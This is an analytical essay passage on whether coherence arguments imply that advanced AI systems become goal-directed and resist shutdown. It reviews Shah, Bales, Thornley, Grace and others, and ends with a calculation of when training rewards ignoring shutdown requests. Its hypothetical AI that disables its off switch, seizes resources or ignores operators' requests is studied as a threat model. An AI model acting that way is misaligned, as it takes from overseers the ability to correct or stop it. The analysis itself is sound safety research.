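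The chooser that goes in circles seems to violate transitivity, the axiom that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The circle disappears, as before, if each outcome includes what else was on offer. To show that the chooser is inconsistent, we would then need to know, for example, whether they prefer B after turning down A to B after turning down C. Nobody can choose between these two, because the first requires A to be the alternative and the second requires C. Dreier calls such preferences "impractical" and notes that no behaviour could reveal them. Even if we leave the offers out of the outcomes, the three choices happen at different times, so we can't be sure that the B in the first choice is the same outcome as the B in the second.

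Dreier's answer is, roughly, to ask the chooser. Their preferences are inconsistent if they tell us that having B is the same to them whatever else was on offer, but may be consistent if the alternatives matter to them. So we need evidence beyond the choices. Asking is reasonable for people, who can usually tell us what they care about. A thermostat can't answer, and for an AI system we would have to look at how it works inside or how its developers trained it. Much of the later debate about Shah's essay concerns these two kinds of evidence.

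### The argument about shutdown

The result matters for AI safety because of an argument that advanced AI systems would resist being switched off. In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. Highly capable agents will be coherent, meaning that they won't make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards when they could have avoided it.
2. Coherent agents maximise expected utility.
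3. Agents that maximise expected utility resist shutdown, because an agent that is switched off can do nothing more to increase its utility.

Bales traces the reasoning behind the first two premises to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI.

The indicator construction shows that the third premise is false as it stands. Suppose a machine sees each day whether its operators have asked it to shut down. One policy is to work until they ask and then shut down. Another is to ignore every request and disable the off switch as soon as possible. Each policy is uniquely optimal for its own indicator, in every environment. Under the first policy's indicator, shutting down on request on day 2 gives a utility of 1, and ignoring the request and running for another hundred years gives 0. A machine that maximises this indicator has no reason to hide the off switch or provoke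 a request, because both would depart from the policy. We therefore can't infer which of the two policies a machine follows just from knowing that it maximises expected utility for some function.

A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that even a twitching robot could be a threat, because it might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous, but said that the twitching robot isn't doing this. Suppose the robot's battery lasts three steps, or ten if it spends the first step plugging itself in. An agent that maximises the number of twitches will plug itself in to get nine twitches instead of three. Under the indicator of "always twitch", three twitches followed by a flat battery have a utility of 1, and plugging in has a utility of 0.

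Another commenter compared the twitching robot with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem that optimal agents will use extra resources. The theorem applies only when the resources let the agent achieve strictly higher utility. A policy always gets the maximum under its own indicator, so extra resources can't increase its utility.

We could weaken the third premise to say that *most* utility functions favour resisting shutdown. But Turner's comparison showed that whether this is true depends on what the utility function takes as input, so we would still need a reason to think that an AI system's utility function is of a kind for which it is true.

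The argument seems to work because "maximises expected utility" can mean different things in the second and third premises:

| What counts as an outcome | Do coherent agents maximise expected utility? | Do such agents resist shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| the whole trajectory | yes, trivially, if they are deterministic | not necessarily |
| the future state of the world | only with further assumptions | often, if most futures they value require them to keep running |

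Neither row makes both premises true without further assumptions.

Shah's essay, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The worst result of this small mistake is a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense when the mistake is about a broad concept, such as what humans value, and the system is already pursuing a goal.

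Shah later added that if AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where the AI can predict everything. In such a world, most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have nothing to apply to, leaving only the requirement that the agent rank outcomes consistently. It would be surprising if we could deduce a catastrophe from that requirement alone.

Shah's essay argues against the claim that intelligence alone implies goals. It does not dispute the separate claim that humans are likely to build AI systems with goals, so it is not an argument that AI is safe. Shah also expects that an agent explicitly programmed with a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, unlike the indicator function of a complicated policy.

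### Are capable agents coherent?

If outcomes are states of the world, the first two premises need a proper defence. The usual defence is that an agent violating the axioms of expected utility theory can lose money for nothing, as the agent that paid for each swap did, and that a highly capable agent wouldn't let this happen.

Bales objects that this defence covers only three of the four axioms, because philosophers have no money-pump argument for *continuity*. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires it to prefer B to a gamble between A and C when C is likely enough, and to prefer the gamble when C is unlikely enough. An agent violates this if it won't accept any risk of C, however small. Such an agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 0.01% risk or a far smaller one. This may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets something it wants for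 the penny. Bales's example is a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a broader criticism in 2023, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must either act as expected utility maximisers or risk choosing strategies that are worse than some available alternative. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes that preferences satisfy its axioms, so it doesn't apply to agents whose preferences violate them.

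Thornley's main target is *completeness*, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, which is A with a penny less, but has no preference between B and either of them. If it starts with A, it might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up a penny poorer. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse A− after giving up A, and keep B.

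One critic, who wrote a book on money pumps, objected that the agent has no reason to follow this rule. When it chooses between B and A−, neither is better than the other, and it shouldn't matter that A was available earlier. Thornley answered that the objection concerns what is rational, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what advanced systems will do. This seems right to me for the shutdown argument, since a system that follows the rule avoids the loss whether or not it has a good reason to follow it.

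Whether Thornley's agent maximises expected utility again depends on what counts as an outcome. If U depends only on the final item, the agent's willingness to swap A for B requires U(B) ≥ U(A), and its willingness on other occasions to swap B for A− requires U(A−) ≥ U(B). Together these imply U(A−) ≥ U(A), which contradicts the agent's preference for A over A−. If U depends on the whole trajectory, it can depend on what the agent turned down earlier, and the indicator makes the agent's policy optimal. So Shah's objection applies to the first row of the table and Thornley's to the second.

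Two works from 2026 show that an agent can also maximise expected utility without avoiding inferior choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, posted in April, examines the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes the mechanism. Under Savage's axioms, an event with positive probability can consist of infinitely many pieces E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each with probability 0. Suppose we add 1/n to an act's utility on each piece Eₙ. The new act is better in every state in the event. But the first N pieces together have probability 0, and the gain on the rest is at most 1/(N + 1), so the expected gain is at most 1/(N + 1) for every N. It is therefore 0, and an expected utility maximiser is indifferent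 between the two acts. This requires infinitely many states, and it can't happen with the probabilities we have used so far, because under them the union of countably many events of probability 0 also has probability 0.

Even where money pumps exist, capable agents may not need to avoid them all. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, presumably because hardly anyone exploits these cycles or because voting has other benefits.

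An agent with cyclic preferences also has a reason not to remove the cycle. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is training a successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to remove or reverse one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse. Bales concludes that we should expect at most a push towards coherence, strongest in situations that an AI system often meets and where others might exploit it.

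### Does pressure towards coherence produce goals?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed Shah's essay and agreed with its mathematics, but thought it attacked a claim that Yudkowsky hadn't made. On Kosoy's reading, coherence arguments assume that an agent has goals and show that expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. Kosoy thought we should study such agents because they are the main source of danger, and because defending against dangerous AI probably requires powerful systems that also make long-term plans.

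This reading makes the coherence arguments more plausible, but it doesn't restore the argument about shutdown, which now depends mostly on the assumption that the agent has goals. Kosoy accepted that expected utility maximisation constrains nothing without further restrictions, and concluded that researchers should look for better ones. Shah similarly told critics that the essay rules out some arguments for AI risk but doesn't show that the risk is small.

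Grace disagrees with Shah more directly. The construction shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely. Grace also argues that an agent can look coherent from the outside without being coherent, because coherence depends on whether its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has.

In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. This sequence is optimal for some utility function. But suppose the program has separate preferences for a gym membership, a better membership and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. It is then wasting money that it prefers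 to save, so both the program and its makers have a reason to change it.

Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. If a program sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on a value in between, such as twelve. It is unlikely to come to value the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. It will also waste less, as a company does when it stops switching between three chief executives with different plans. It will then pursue roughly the same things as before, but more effectively.

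This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards goals, but only on agents that already have something like preferences. AI Impacts describes a "non-zero pressure" on systems that are goal-directed to some minimal degree. Grace also says that we don't know how strong the pressure is, and that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

The pressure towards coherence doesn't clearly favour resisting shutdown either. Suppose a program has two goals, finishing its tasks and obeying shutdown requests, and weighs them inconsistently. It could become consistent by always putting the task first or by always putting the request first, and coherence alone doesn't favour one over the other. If the program already puts requests first in every case, there is no inconsistency to remove.

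In the discussion under Grace's article, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that the main thing missing was an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser, rather than a stronger argument about probabilities. If we define the agent's utility function by its behaviour alone, the claim that it is such a maximiser is empty. If we define it by the agent's internal preferences, we need an account of what those are. Grace admits that this isn't obvious, and compares an agent to a parked car with a couple inside. One couple may be happy where they are, while another can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stand still, but we would expect the second to move once the couple agree.

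Part of the disagreement with Shah was about the word "imply" in the essay's original title, which said that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour. A participant in the discussion pointed out that "imply" often means "make likely" in everyday speech, and suggested "entail", which the title now uses.

### What does training select for?

Years after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky commented that it missed how the argument works. Developers train AI systems by grading what they achieve, and a system that pays to trade in circles will get worse grades than one that keeps its money. One can always say that the first system prefers histories with circular trades, but training would remove such a preference. Yudkowsky thought evolution had done the same to animals, which is why most of them don't waste energy running in circles.

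Another researcher replied that Yudkowsky's comment about training supplies the premise Shah had said was missing, which is that the agent cares about outcomes. The argument must also show that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things such as resisting shutdown. The researcher thought the comment was a good argument for the missing premise, especially now that developers train models with rewards for reaching answers that a computer can check, and expected future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default. But this is a prediction about how people will train AI, and no theorem guarantees it. The researcher thought this gap was important because it leaves room for AI systems that also care about other things.

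A third participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments like Yudkowsky's. The researcher answered with the example of a pretend stock market in a classroom where the students don't care about ending up with the most play money, and only want the prices to show numbers they find funny. There would be easy profits everywhere, and nobody would take them. The objector replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade consistently. Both can be right, because competition for money favours traders who act as if they want money, but only if some such traders are present and losing money limits what the others can do.

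Developers could also try to train systems to have goals about their actions as well as the results. In May 2026, a writer on the same forum described a trading program that copies a profit-maximising trader whenever that trader would do something legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This policy is optimal for its indicator function, and the program earns as much as the original except where the original would break the law. The writer acknowledged that such a program is harder to train, because profits are visible every day while courts take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal. Training the original first and then a program to imitate it might double the cost, and a capable enough original could do harm before anyone copied it.

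Whether training encourages a program to resist shutdown depends on what the developers grade. Suppose a program gets 1 point for finishing a task, and in 10% of training runs its operators ask it to shut down before it has finished. A program that complies averages 0.9 points, and one that ignores the requests and finishes averages 1, so training on results alone favours resistance. If the developers deduct p points each time the program ignores a request, it averages 1 − 0.1p, and complying scores higher whenever p is more than 1. If no requests occur during training, both programs average 1 point, and the grades give no reason to expect one rather than the other.
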